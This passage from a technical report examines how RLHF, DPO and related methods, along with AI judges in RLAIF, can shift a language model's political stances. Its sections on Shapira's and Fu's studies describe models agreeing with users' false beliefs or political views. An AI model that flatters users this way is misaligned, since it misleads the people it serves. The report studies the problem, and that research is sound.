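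Siththaranjan and colleagues change the reward model instead. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores, and a wide range can reveal disagreement. They tested it on HH-RLHF without labelling which comparisons concerned helpfulness and which harmlessness. In one version, the answers' text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined, a drop which revealed that the scores also depended on the missing labels.

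They then scored each answer by the bottom end of its range (the 1st percentile). On prompts that try to trick a chatbot into harmful behavior, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best model using this cautious scoring. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer fell from 68% to 66%. On political questions, the same scoring would probably mark down any answer that some raters strongly dislike, and so favor bland ones.

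### Leanings that come from the reward model itself

The reward model extrapolates from raters' choices to new answers, using what the underlying language model already learned. Liu and colleagues describe the reward as a weighted sum of features that the language model extracts from the text. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 of these features. The preference pairs determine the weights, and full training also adjusts the features, but the initial features come from pretraining. If "freedom" and "love" fit the raters' choices equally well, which one scores higher can depend on the starting model.

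Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether reward models favor one side in politics. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. On abortion, for instance, one statement defends a woman's right to choose and the other says abortion should be illegal. Three openly available reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

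This result alone can't show where the leaning came from. The three reward models differ in size, base model and training data, and one of them, UltraRM, was trained on GPT-4's scores as well as human choices. The raters might have preferred left-leaning answers, or the leaning might have been there before preference training.

To take subjective preferences out of the picture, Fulay and colleagues trained their own reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, a family of base models, and four datasets:

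- common misconceptions and other tricky questions (TruthfulQA)
- claims about people, places and things from Wikipedia (FEVER)
- school science (SciQ)
- simple facts and falsehoods written by AI models

In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements still scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size.

The researchers checked whether political content in the datasets or word patterns could explain the leaning. Political content made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and they removed what they found before training. Word patterns could be responsible if, for example, false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more negations. A simple model that sees only short word sequences showed a similar leaning on the AI-written facts but not on the other three datasets. The cause remains unknown. *Identifying Political Bias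 in AI*, in Communications of the ACM, gives one possible explanation, that the models already associate truth with certain political leanings and training on facts strengthens the association.

The leaning also varied by topic. Both the openly available reward models and the ones trained on facts favored the left on climate, energy and labor unions, but the right on taxes. The test statements may not be perfectly balanced, since an AI model wrote them. When another model, Gemma, classified them, it gave left-leaning statements an average 81% chance of being liberal, but right-leaning ones only a 65% chance of being conservative. Some of the right-leaning statements used language more typical of the left.

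Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used a design that can isolate the effect of the starting model. They began with ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. They then compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency (individual achievement, as in "success" or "freedom") and communion (relationships, as in "love" or "friends").

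Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the *worst* thing ever, which suggests that the scores reflect what the words mean and not just how common they are. Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. On average, Llama-based models had about four communion words and two agency words, while Gemma-based models had five and none.

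The same contrast appeared in the language models themselves, including versions with no post-training. Christian and colleagues also rearranged the formula for the optimum to find the reward that would turn one model into another. Up to a constant, this reward is β · log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)), where the ratio is how much more likely the second model is to give each answer. They weighted it by the answer's probability to ignore tokens that neither model would ever use. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, the reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

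In a controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models, one from Llama and one from Gemma, on identical preference data with identical settings, so any consistent difference between the two must come from the starting models. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but then stopped closing. More data reduced it further, though mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 preference pairs.

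One group of existing reward models still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs, but this may be a special case because their training method is designed to preserve abilities of the original language model. The controlled experiment started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, so by itself it shows that reward models inherit from their starting model, but not that what they inherit comes from pretraining. The evidence for pretraining is the matching pattern in the base models.

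These results make it more plausible that the left-wing leaning Fulay and colleagues found came from the base model. All 12 of the reward models trained on facts started from Pythia, and a leaning inherited from Pythia would show up across different datasets. But agency and communion aren't political positions, so the results don't establish the cause of the leaning. Testing this explanation would require repeating the experiment with several base models and comparing them on the same political statements.

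If this inheritance extends to politics, the starting model influences the final answers twice, once as the reference model and once through the rewards. Even a small effect on the rewards could matter. If raters split 50/50 on immigration but the reward model favors the supporting answer by 0.1, a model that starts at even odds would end at 52% support with β = 1 and 73% with β = 0.1.

However, neither group of researchers trained a policy with these reward models. They scored isolated statements and single words, whereas a policy learns from full answers that it writes itself. A chatbot rarely answers a political question with a slogan, and a balanced answer may score higher than a partisan one. Suppose a neutral answer has a reward of 2, a left-wing one 1 and a right-wing one 0.5, and the reference model gives each a third of the time. At β = 1, training raises the neutral share to 63%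 and lowers the left-wing share to 23%, even though the reward model prefers the left-wing answer to the right-wing one.

### Rewards for agreeing with the user

Raters can also teach a model to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. The reward then depends on the opinion in the prompt, so an answer in favor of immigration would score higher if the user supports immigration than if the user opposes it.

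Shapira and colleagues analyze how this could happen when a user holds a false belief, so that an answer either agrees with the mistake or corrects it. They average, over pairs of answers, the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices and this average is positive, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher reward on average. When training optimizes weakly for that reward, the difference is enough to make the policy more sycophantic.

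A slight preference among raters can have a large effect. If they prefer the agreeing answer by 55 to 45, the formula raises a model's rate of agreement from 50% to 88% at β = 0.1. But the average log-odds can be negative even when raters favor agreement in most pairs. If they favor it by 55 to 45 in nine pairs and reject it by 95 to 5 in a tenth, the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences.

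Raters may like the agreeing answer because it sounds supportive, or because they share the user's belief. Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues, who cite this finding, conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, since that person's beliefs then affect both. The HH-RLHF dataset was collected this way, but they did not test the conjecture.

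They tested existing reward models on questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all. The agreeing answers got the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the correcting answers did for the rest.

Next, Shapira and colleagues checked whether these scores predict behavior. They had an SFT model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-N sampling). Generating more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. A PPO-trained version of the model was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT model. These experiments come closer to testing RLHF than scoring statements alone does, although best-of-N only selects among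 a model's answers and doesn't retrain it.

The experiments don't transfer directly to political questions, because most of those have no correct answer. But the theory suggests that political questions may be especially exposed to the shift. It is largest when the model starts out about equally likely to agree or disagree, and it disappears when the model starts out almost never agreeing. An even split is more likely on a question about immigration quotas than on one about the capital of France.

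A test that averages over many prompts could miss this kind of change. If half the users favor immigration and half oppose it, a model that agrees with every user takes each side half the time, and so can a model that ignores their views. To tell the two apart, a tester has to ask the same question with and without the user's opinion.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is β · log(m₁/m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) for agreeing and correcting answers. If this number is negative, no penalty is needed. In the 55/45 example it is 0.2, the same as the advantage that raters gave to agreement. The researchers prove that this penalty changes the policy as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. Applying it also requires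 a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer expresses agreement through emphasis or selective framing.

An August 2026 experiment by Fu and colleagues showed that current models adapt their political answers to the user. When a prompt gave both the user's political identity and an opinion, the answers generally shifted less than the sum of the shifts each caused alone. The researchers also told five of the 13 models to adopt a political persona of their own. This mostly changed the models' starting positions and had limited effect on how far users could move them. Because the experiment tested finished models, we can't tell from the results how much of the sycophancy came from raters.

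## DPO: training on the comparisons directly

DPO rearranges the formula for the optimal RLHF policy to give the reward for which a given policy would be best. Raters' choices can then train the policy directly.

### Turning the formula around

The RLHF optimum is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

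The first term is easy to compute by running both models on the answer. Z(x) is not, because it is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and β · log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels out. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

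Rafailov and colleagues call β · log(π/π_ref) the implicit reward. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, so in principle DPO loses nothing by dropping the separate reward model.

The loss can be written more simply as −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. If raters split 60/40 in favor of the answer that supports immigration, the average loss is lowest when βΔ = 0.405. At β = 0.1, Δ is therefore 4.05, which takes a model from even odds between the two answers to 98% for the one that supports immigration. In theory, then, DPO reduces the minority's opinion as much as RLHF does.

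### One pair, step by step

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected answer −18. A log-probability of −20 is about 2 in a billion, which is normal for a whole answer because it multiplies the probabilities of many tokens. The rejected answer starts out about seven times as likely as the chosen one. The table shows two places where training with β = 0.1 could take the policy:

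| | Chosen | Rejected | Δ | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −18 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Chosen answer rises | −19 | −22 | 5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| Both answers fall | −22 | −27 | 7 | 0.403 | 0.33 |

The last column comes from the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training steps the opposite way. For one pair, the gradient is:

−β · w · (∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)), where w = σ(−βΔ)

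The part in brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight w is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the language model degenerate. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so Δ is 0 and every pair has a weight of one half, whether it is about immigration or formatting.

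β also limits how far the model moves by controlling how quickly the weight falls. The weight reaches 0.1 once the log-odds have risen by 2.2 when β = 1, but only after a rise of 22 when β = 0.1, so a pair keeps changing the model for much longer at the smaller β.

Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO only partly shifted a model towards a stance it had rarely taken before. One simple explanation is the model's starting point, which matters here as it does in RLHF. A rise of 2 in the log-odds takes a stance from 50% to 88%, but from 10% only to 45%. Bhatia and colleagues instead write that the gradient is strongest when the reference model already finds the chosen answer likely, and that a smaller β holds DPO closer to the reference model. Neither claim follows from the formulas. The claim about β could still be correct for a short run, because β also multiplies the gradient, so a small β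 can mean smaller early steps with some optimisers.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

In the last row of the table, the chosen answer has fallen to about a seventh of its original probability. The loss is still lower than in the row above because it depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and the rejected answer has fallen much further. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss.

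Probabilities add up to 1, so other answers must gain what these two lose. Suppose a model can support higher immigration, stay neutral or oppose it, and the only training pair prefers support to neutrality. These numbers are invented:

| | Support (chosen) | Neutral (rejected) | Oppose (not in the pair) | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | 60% | 6% | 34% | 0.585 |
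| Outcome B | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.585 |

Support is ten times as likely as neutrality in both outcomes, so the loss is the same. But in outcome B the model mostly opposes immigration, a position no rater chose. Which outcome occurs depends on how the network's parameters link the three answers.

Razin and colleagues produced a small version of outcome B. They trained each model on a single prompt, which contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed, and limited the answers to one token. After they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were mainly other spellings of "yes". They call the first kind of displacement catastrophic and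 the second benign.

They explain this through the vectors that a language model stores for its tokens. A token becomes likely when its vector lines up with the model's internal state. Training on a one-token pair moves that state towards the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, so subtracting "Never" from "No" removes much of what makes "No" negative, and the remainder can point towards "Yes".

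For longer answers, Razin and colleagues used the model's internal states to score how similar the two answers in a pair were. On UltraFeedback, training on the highest-scoring pairs lowered the probability of the chosen answers the most, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. The number of characters two answers shared did not predict the effect.

They also found displacement in full written answers. They had two chat models answer unsafe prompts, marked refusals as better than compliance, and ran DPO. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model picked the better one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts then fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, although the training was meant only to teach refusal. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the fall. Adding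 an SFT term to the loss also prevented it but raised refusals less.

If a dataset contains many pairs in which both answers support immigration and differ only in style, DPO could move probability away from supportive answers altogether. This is an inference from the refusal experiment, which did not measure political stances. The effect may usually be small. Bhatia and colleagues found that the paired answers in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF mostly take similar stances, yet DPO on those datasets changed the models' stances only slightly. Razin and colleagues also suspect that displacement is often benign in general chat training.

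### The claim that both methods share an optimum

Researchers often describe DPO and RLHF as equivalent. The proof in Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, is that both have the same optimal policy when the Bradley-Terry model fits the true preferences. To turn this into a prediction about two real models, one needs several more premises:

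- there are enough comparisons to estimate how often raters prefer each answer
- the pairs cover the answers that the trained model would give
- the policy is flexible enough to represent the optimum
- training actually reaches the optimum

Each of these can fail in practice, with different consequences for a model's opinions.

#### One label for each pair

In HH-RLHF, one crowdworker judged each pair, so every pair looks unanimous and the data don't show how raters would split. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of an answer that 80% of people prefer. With only a few labels, all of them may favor that answer, as would happen about half the time with three raters. The estimated preference is then 100%, which requires an infinite reward difference, and the best policy never gives the rejected answer, whatever the value of β.

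RLHF has the same problem in principle. In practice, according to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, developers regularize the reward model so that its scores stay finite, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although stopping training early can partly replace it.

The effect on opinions depends heavily on whether the network treats the pairs as related. Suppose 60 of 100 pairs about immigration favor the supporting answer and 40 favor the opposing one. If the network learns a general preference for supporting answers, the 40 opposing labels limit that preference, and Δ stops at 4.05. If it memorizes each pair separately, Δ for each pair keeps growing in the direction of its label, without limit. Real training presumably falls somewhere in between, but this is inferred from the formula, and the researchers didn't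 measure it.

Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives Δ a target. In the form that Lambert presents, the loss is:

IPO loss = (Δ − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1 the target is 5. For the pair worked through above, the IPO loss is 25 before training. It falls to 0 when the chosen answer rises to −19 and the rejected one falls to −22, but it is 4 when they are at −22 and −27. IPO therefore penalizes widening the gap past the target, which DPO rewards.

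With a 60/40 split, 60 pairs pull Δ towards +5 and 40 pull it towards −5, so the best value is the average, +1. A model that started at 50% support would end at 73%, compared with 98% for DPO at the same β. The same β need not mean the same strength in the two methods, so a developer could choose values that bring the results closer. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on toy problems with a few possible answers, not on a language model's opinions.

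IPO doesn't prevent displacement. Log-probabilities of −22 and −25 also give a Δ of 5 and a loss of zero, even though the chosen answer is less likely than before. Razin and colleagues repeated their experiments with IPO and found similar results.

#### Answers that are missing from the data

Opposition to immigration rose unchecked in outcome B because no pair contained an answer opposing immigration. PPO would probably have countered the rise indirectly. As the policy started writing such answers, the reward model would have given them low scores, which would have made them rarer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that developers should not use DPO when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly.

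PPO penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, measuring the change on answers the policy has just written. Basic DPO compares the two models only on the stored answers, so it doesn't directly penalize changes in other answers.

Online DPO reduces this problem by using fresh answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which the current policy writes several answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The highest and lowest scorers become a new pair, the DPO loss is applied to that pair, and the cycle repeats. If the policy began to oppose immigration, answers opposing it would then appear in the training data. Whether they were marked as chosen or rejected would depend on the reward model, so any leaning in that model would again affect the policy.

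Using the model's own answers is not enough if they are collected only once. The pairs in the refusal experiment came from the model that Razin and colleagues were training, and refusals still fell. Online DPO keeps sampling new answers from the policy as it changes.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) examines why versions of DPO that repeat this cycle usually beat the basic one. In controlled experiments, Zhang found that the separate preference model was a key factor. Zhang therefore trained such a model and used its estimated preference probabilities to train the policy without new answers. This performed about as well as iterative DPO and cut training time by about 42%. Because the policy learns from probabilities instead of all-or-nothing labels, the method might also preserve more of the disagreement among raters,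 but the tests covered chat quality and other tasks, not opinions.

#### A policy that cannot represent the optimum

The derivation assumes that training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and answers, so changing one answer's probability changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then produces a compromise that depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. This compromise can reverse the raters' ranking even when the data are unlimited and free of errors.

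Their example has three answers and a model with one adjustable parameter. Applied to immigration, suppose the rewards are 3 for a neutral answer, 2 for a supporting one and 1 for an opposing one. The model starts by giving each answer a third of the time, and its parameter can only make support more likely and neutrality less likely, or the reverse. Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between support and opposition. Raters prefer support to opposition, so DPO makes support more likely. At β = 1, support rises to 67% and the neutral answer, which raters like best, falls to 9%. RLHF with an accurate reward model would instead raise the neutral answer to about 67%.

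Large language models are much more flexible than this, so the example shows only that such a reversal is possible. It is still a reason to check whether a dataset's pairs mostly compare one partisan answer with another, because DPO could then make neutral answers rarer even when raters like them. Gopalan and colleagues add variables to the DPO loss to bring its solution closer to RLHF's, and the modified method consistently outperformed DPO at matching preferences held back from training.

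An RLHF reward model can also be too simple. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which method does better with unlimited data, judged by the raters' true reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
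| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

Online DPO does not always close the gap in the bottom-left case. It can beat both methods when the policy and the reward model are limited in the same way.

Shi and colleagues also found that RLHF has an advantage when data is limited. If the true reward depends on only k of d features, DPO's error after n comparisons is proportional to d/n, while a suitable reward model's error is roughly proportional to (k log d)/n. With 4,096 features, 10 of which matter, DPO's error would be about 50 times larger, ignoring constants. The proof requires a reward model trained in a way that favors explanations with few features, and ordinary reward models aren't necessarily trained this way. When they are, RLHF should need fewer comparisons to determine whether raters reward an answer's politics or its organization.

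#### Training that stops short

Rafailov and colleagues' experiments show that two methods with the same optimum can produce different models. They trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier providing the true reward. At every distance from the reference model, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO received the classifier's scores directly. Both methods have the same objective, so PPO must have fallen short of the optimum.

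DPO runs also stop before convergence, often on purpose, so a model's final opinions can depend on the learning rate and the number of training steps as well as on the preferences in the data. A model whose run ends early will keep more of the opinions it had after SFT. Two models trained on the same labels with the same β could therefore end up with different opinions.

### Prompts that the raters never saw

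Unlike RLHF, basic DPO trains only on prompts that have a pair of compared responses. If none of those prompts mentions immigration, any change in the model's answers about immigration is a side effect of training on other topics.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) treats Gemma-2B models trained with DPO as reward models and tests whether their implicit rewards rank new answers correctly. In one test, the models learned from comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and then ranked summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts were similar to those in training, but different models had written the answers. In both tests, the implicit rewards were consistently less accurate than an explicit reward model.

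Rafailov and colleagues had earlier found what looks like the opposite, but they measured how well models write rather than how well they rank. They trained DPO and PPO models to summarize Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for the PPO model's. A poorly tuned PPO run can produce a model that writes badly even when the reward model is good.

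We can't tell from either result which method spreads political leanings further. An explicit reward model that generalizes well could extend raters' preferences on taxes to immigration more faithfully. It could also apply its own inherited leanings to thousands of prompts that no rater judged. DPO doesn't use a reward model to score such prompts, but its effect on unfamiliar topics is harder to predict. To test this, researchers would need to train models with each method on the same pairs about one political topic, then measure their stances on others.

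### DPO and PPO today

DPO's early advantage came partly from weak PPO baselines. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. For dialogue, they could not get a publicly available PPO model trained on HH-RLHF to outperform the untuned Pythia base model. Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF at the time, and that even DPO didn't work well until about the fall of 2023.

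Later comparisons are more favorable to PPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reviews two of them. Xu and coauthors found that carefully tuned PPO was better than DPO. Ivison and coauthors found that switching from DPO to PPO improved results by 2.5%, compared with 8% from switching to better preference data. The review recommends PPO when the data cover few kinds of answers and the developer can afford 4 to 8 times DPO's training cost. On HH-RLHF, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports 42 wins for PPO, 30 for DPO and 28 ties, with GPT-4 as the judge.

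The present view is that neither method is always better. Liu and colleagues favor an explicit reward model when comparisons are scarce or the model of preferences may be wrong, and DPO when the policy is flexible enough to capture the preferences. All these evaluations of the two methods concern the quality of answers, so a 2.5% gain doesn't show whether the two models would take the same side on immigration.

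### SimPO and ORPO

Two later variants drop the reference model. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) uses the average log-probability per token as its implicit reward, and requires the chosen answer to lead by a margin γ:

SimPO loss = −log σ((β/|chosen|) · log π(chosen) − (β/|rejected|) · log π(rejected) − γ)

Here |chosen| and |rejected| are the lengths of the answers in tokens, and β only sets the scale of the reward. Suppose the chosen answer in the worked pair has 10 tokens and the rejected one has 6. Their average log-probabilities per token are −2 and −3, so SimPO ranks the pair correctly before any training. DPO starts from a tie because it measures only how far the log-probabilities have moved from the reference model's.

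*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO as the default for developers with moderate computing power, partly because dividing by length counteracts a preference for long answers. SimPO's loss has no reference model, so no term in it keeps the policy close to the opinions it had after SFT. The margin γ may still limit how far the policy moves, because a pair affects training less and less once the chosen answer leads the rejected one by more than γ.

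ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines SFT and preference training in one stage. It trains the model to imitate the chosen answers and adds a term that raises their odds relative to the rejected ones. Imitation helps keep the chosen answers' probability from falling, but it also teaches the model whatever stance those answers take, even when the rejected answers take the same one.

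## RLAIF: when another model does the judging

RLAIF keeps RLHF's formula for the best policy but uses an AI model's preferences in place of human ones. One AI judge can label the whole dataset, so any leaning it has affects every pair, whereas a group of forty human raters would bring forty sets of opinions.

### Constitutional AI step by step

Anthropic's aim with Constitutional AI was to train a model to avoid harmful answers without human labels for harmlessness. The method has two stages, as Liu and colleagues explain. The first is a form of SFT:

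1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that invites bad behavior.
2. The same model reads its answer alongside a principle from the constitution, writes a critique and revises the answer. It can repeat this with other principles.
3. The developer fine-tunes a model on the revised answers.

The second stage is RLAIF:

4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that fits a principle better.
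5. The developer trains a reward model on these choices and uses it for reinforcement learning.

Both stages can change a model's opinions. Suppose a user asks for a leaflet saying that immigrants are ruining the town, and the model writes it. Under a principle against hateful content, the critique is that the leaflet blames a whole group of people. The revision might argue for lower immigration on the grounds that housing is short, or it might drop the argument and praise the town's diversity. The principle allows either revision, but only the second teaches the model to stop arguing for lower immigration.

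Bai and colleagues drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison in step 4. Crowdworkers judged the final model less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels. It was also less evasive, and tended to explain why it objected to a request instead of changing the subject.

### The same pairs with a different judge

Constitutional AI changed several things at once, whereas Lee and colleagues changed only the judge. They gave PaLM 2 instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then two numbered answers to choose between. For the label, they used the model's probabilities that the next token would be "1" or "2".

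The order of the answers affected the result, especially with smaller judges, so the researchers averaged over both orders, as Bladon and Bent did with countries. For example, a judge might give the answer supporting immigration a probability of 80% when it comes first but only 30% when it comes second, which makes the label 55%. Averaging doesn't remove any preference the judge has for one side of the argument.

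The reward model learned to reproduce these percentages, and people evaluated the trained models:

| | SFT only | RLHF | RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences between RLHF and RLAIF on summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, people preferred the two methods' outputs about equally often. Training on human and AI labels together was no better than training on human labels alone.

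The harmlessness result is the most relevant to values. Both models learned from the same pairs of answers with the same algorithm, so the 12-point difference comes from the labels. Changing the judge can therefore change a model's behavior on a value-laden task even when the general quality of its answers stays the same. But the raters only judged whether replies were harmful, so we don't know whether the models' opinions differed.

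### Scores without a reward model

A reward model learns from answers that the policy wrote at the start of training, so it becomes less reliable as the policy changes. The direct variant of RLAIF avoids this problem by having the judge score each new answer during training. Lee and colleagues averaged the possible scores from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, and rescaled the result to between −1 and 1. If the judge puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8, the average is 7.5, which becomes about 0.44.

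People preferred the direct method's summaries to the SFT model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for standard RLAIF with the same small judge. In the helpfulness experiment, the judge was an exact copy of the model being trained, and people still preferred the trained model's replies 66% of the time.

A judge's slight leaning affects the two methods differently. Suppose the judge always scores supporting answers one point higher than opposing ones. With direct scoring, the reward difference is 0.22, which takes a model from even odds to 56% support at β = 1 and 90% at β = 0.1. If the developer instead pairs the answers and records only which one scored higher, the supporting answer wins every time, and the labels would be the same if the gap were only a tenth of a point.

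### How a consistent judge changes the answers

Raters who split 60/40 in favor of support for immigration produce a reward difference of 0.405. If a judge picks the supporting answer 95 times in 100, the difference is log(95/5), or 2.94. The formula for the optimum then gives these shares of supporting answers:

| Share before training | β | Raters split 60/40 | Judge splits 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
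| 50% | 1 | 60% | 95% |
| 10% | 1 | 14% | 68% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 98% | over 99.9% |

The second row may matter most in practice. A model that mostly opposes immigration barely changes when it is trained on the raters' preferences, but it ends up mostly supporting immigration when it is trained on the judge's. When β is small, the two outcomes are nearly the same.

This can happen even when the judge and the raters agree on which answer is better, if the judge picks that answer more consistently.

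The way a developer records the judge's choices can reduce this effect. Bai and colleagues found that when the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. They limited these to between 40% and 60%, because the model otherwise learned to give more extreme answers. In the example above, this would turn the judge's 95% into 60%, and training would have the same result as using the raters' choices. Zephyr's developers instead reduced GPT-4's scores to a chosen and a rejected answer, which discarded how strongly GPT-4 preferred one over the other.

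### Where the judge's opinions come from

An AI judge can get an opinion from its written principles, from its own training or from the wording of its instructions.

A principle can openly favor one side, as "Choose the answer that is more welcoming to newcomers" would in nearly every pair of answers about immigration. Most published principles are more general. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, for example, drew partly on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to seek asylum. That right counts against an answer calling for an end to all asylum, but it doesn't settle how many work visas a country should issue.

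When the principles don't settle which answer is better, the judge's own political leanings can affect its choice. Many judges are chat models, and Rozado found that ordinary chat models lean left on several measures. The Convovo study found that, when forced to choose, GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always picked Democrats and Grok 4.7 nearly always picked Republicans. If those preferences carry over to comparing answers, the two models would label the same pairs of political answers very differently. They may not carry over, because a judge chooses between answers rather than candidates, and it could prefer the better-argued answer whichever side that answer takes.

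A judge that is a copy of the policy can strengthen the model's existing opinions but adds no new ones. Suppose a model supports immigration in 60% of its answers and, as a judge, also prefers supporting answers by 60 to 40. Training at β = 1 multiplies these odds and raises support to 69%. At β = 0.1, support reaches 99%.

The wording of the judge's instructions also changes its choices. Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on the summaries, using the same model as the judge each time, and measured how often it agreed with raters. Agreement was 78.0% with detailed instructions and a request for step-by-step reasoning, but 69.8% with detailed instructions and eight worked examples. Worked examples could give a judge a political leaning if the preferred answers all happened to take the same side.

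A researcher could separate these influences by giving a judge a fixed set of response pairs on political topics and changing only the principles, only the wording or only the model. This takes much less compute than most experiments in this field because it doesn't require training a policy.

### Less noise and more bias

According to Manning's *Synthetic Data*, a publisher's overview of a chapter by Nathan Lambert, human preference data is, as a rule of thumb, noisier but less biased than AI preference data.

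Noise is random error, which averages out over many labels, but bias remains. If raters with no overall leaning label 10,000 pairs of responses about immigration, they will usually favor the supportive response within a percentage point of 50% of the time, however careless they are. If a judge favors it 60% of the time, collecting more labels will measure that rate more precisely but won't bring it closer to 50%.

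Less noise in the labels also makes training shift the model further. Suppose raters would prefer the supporting answer 90% of the time if they read carefully, but half of them click at random. The labels then split 70/30, and at β = 1 a model that started at even odds ends at 70% support. An AI judge with the same 90% preference and no random choices would bring the model to 90%. An AI judge can therefore move a model further than human raters do without being more biased than they are.

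The claim that human data has low bias is doubtful for political opinions. About 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the labels for HH-RLHF, and a group that small can easily lean one way. The better argument for human raters is that there are usually several, so their leanings can partly cancel out. Developers could get some of the same benefit by using several AI judges, but only if the judges' leanings differ.

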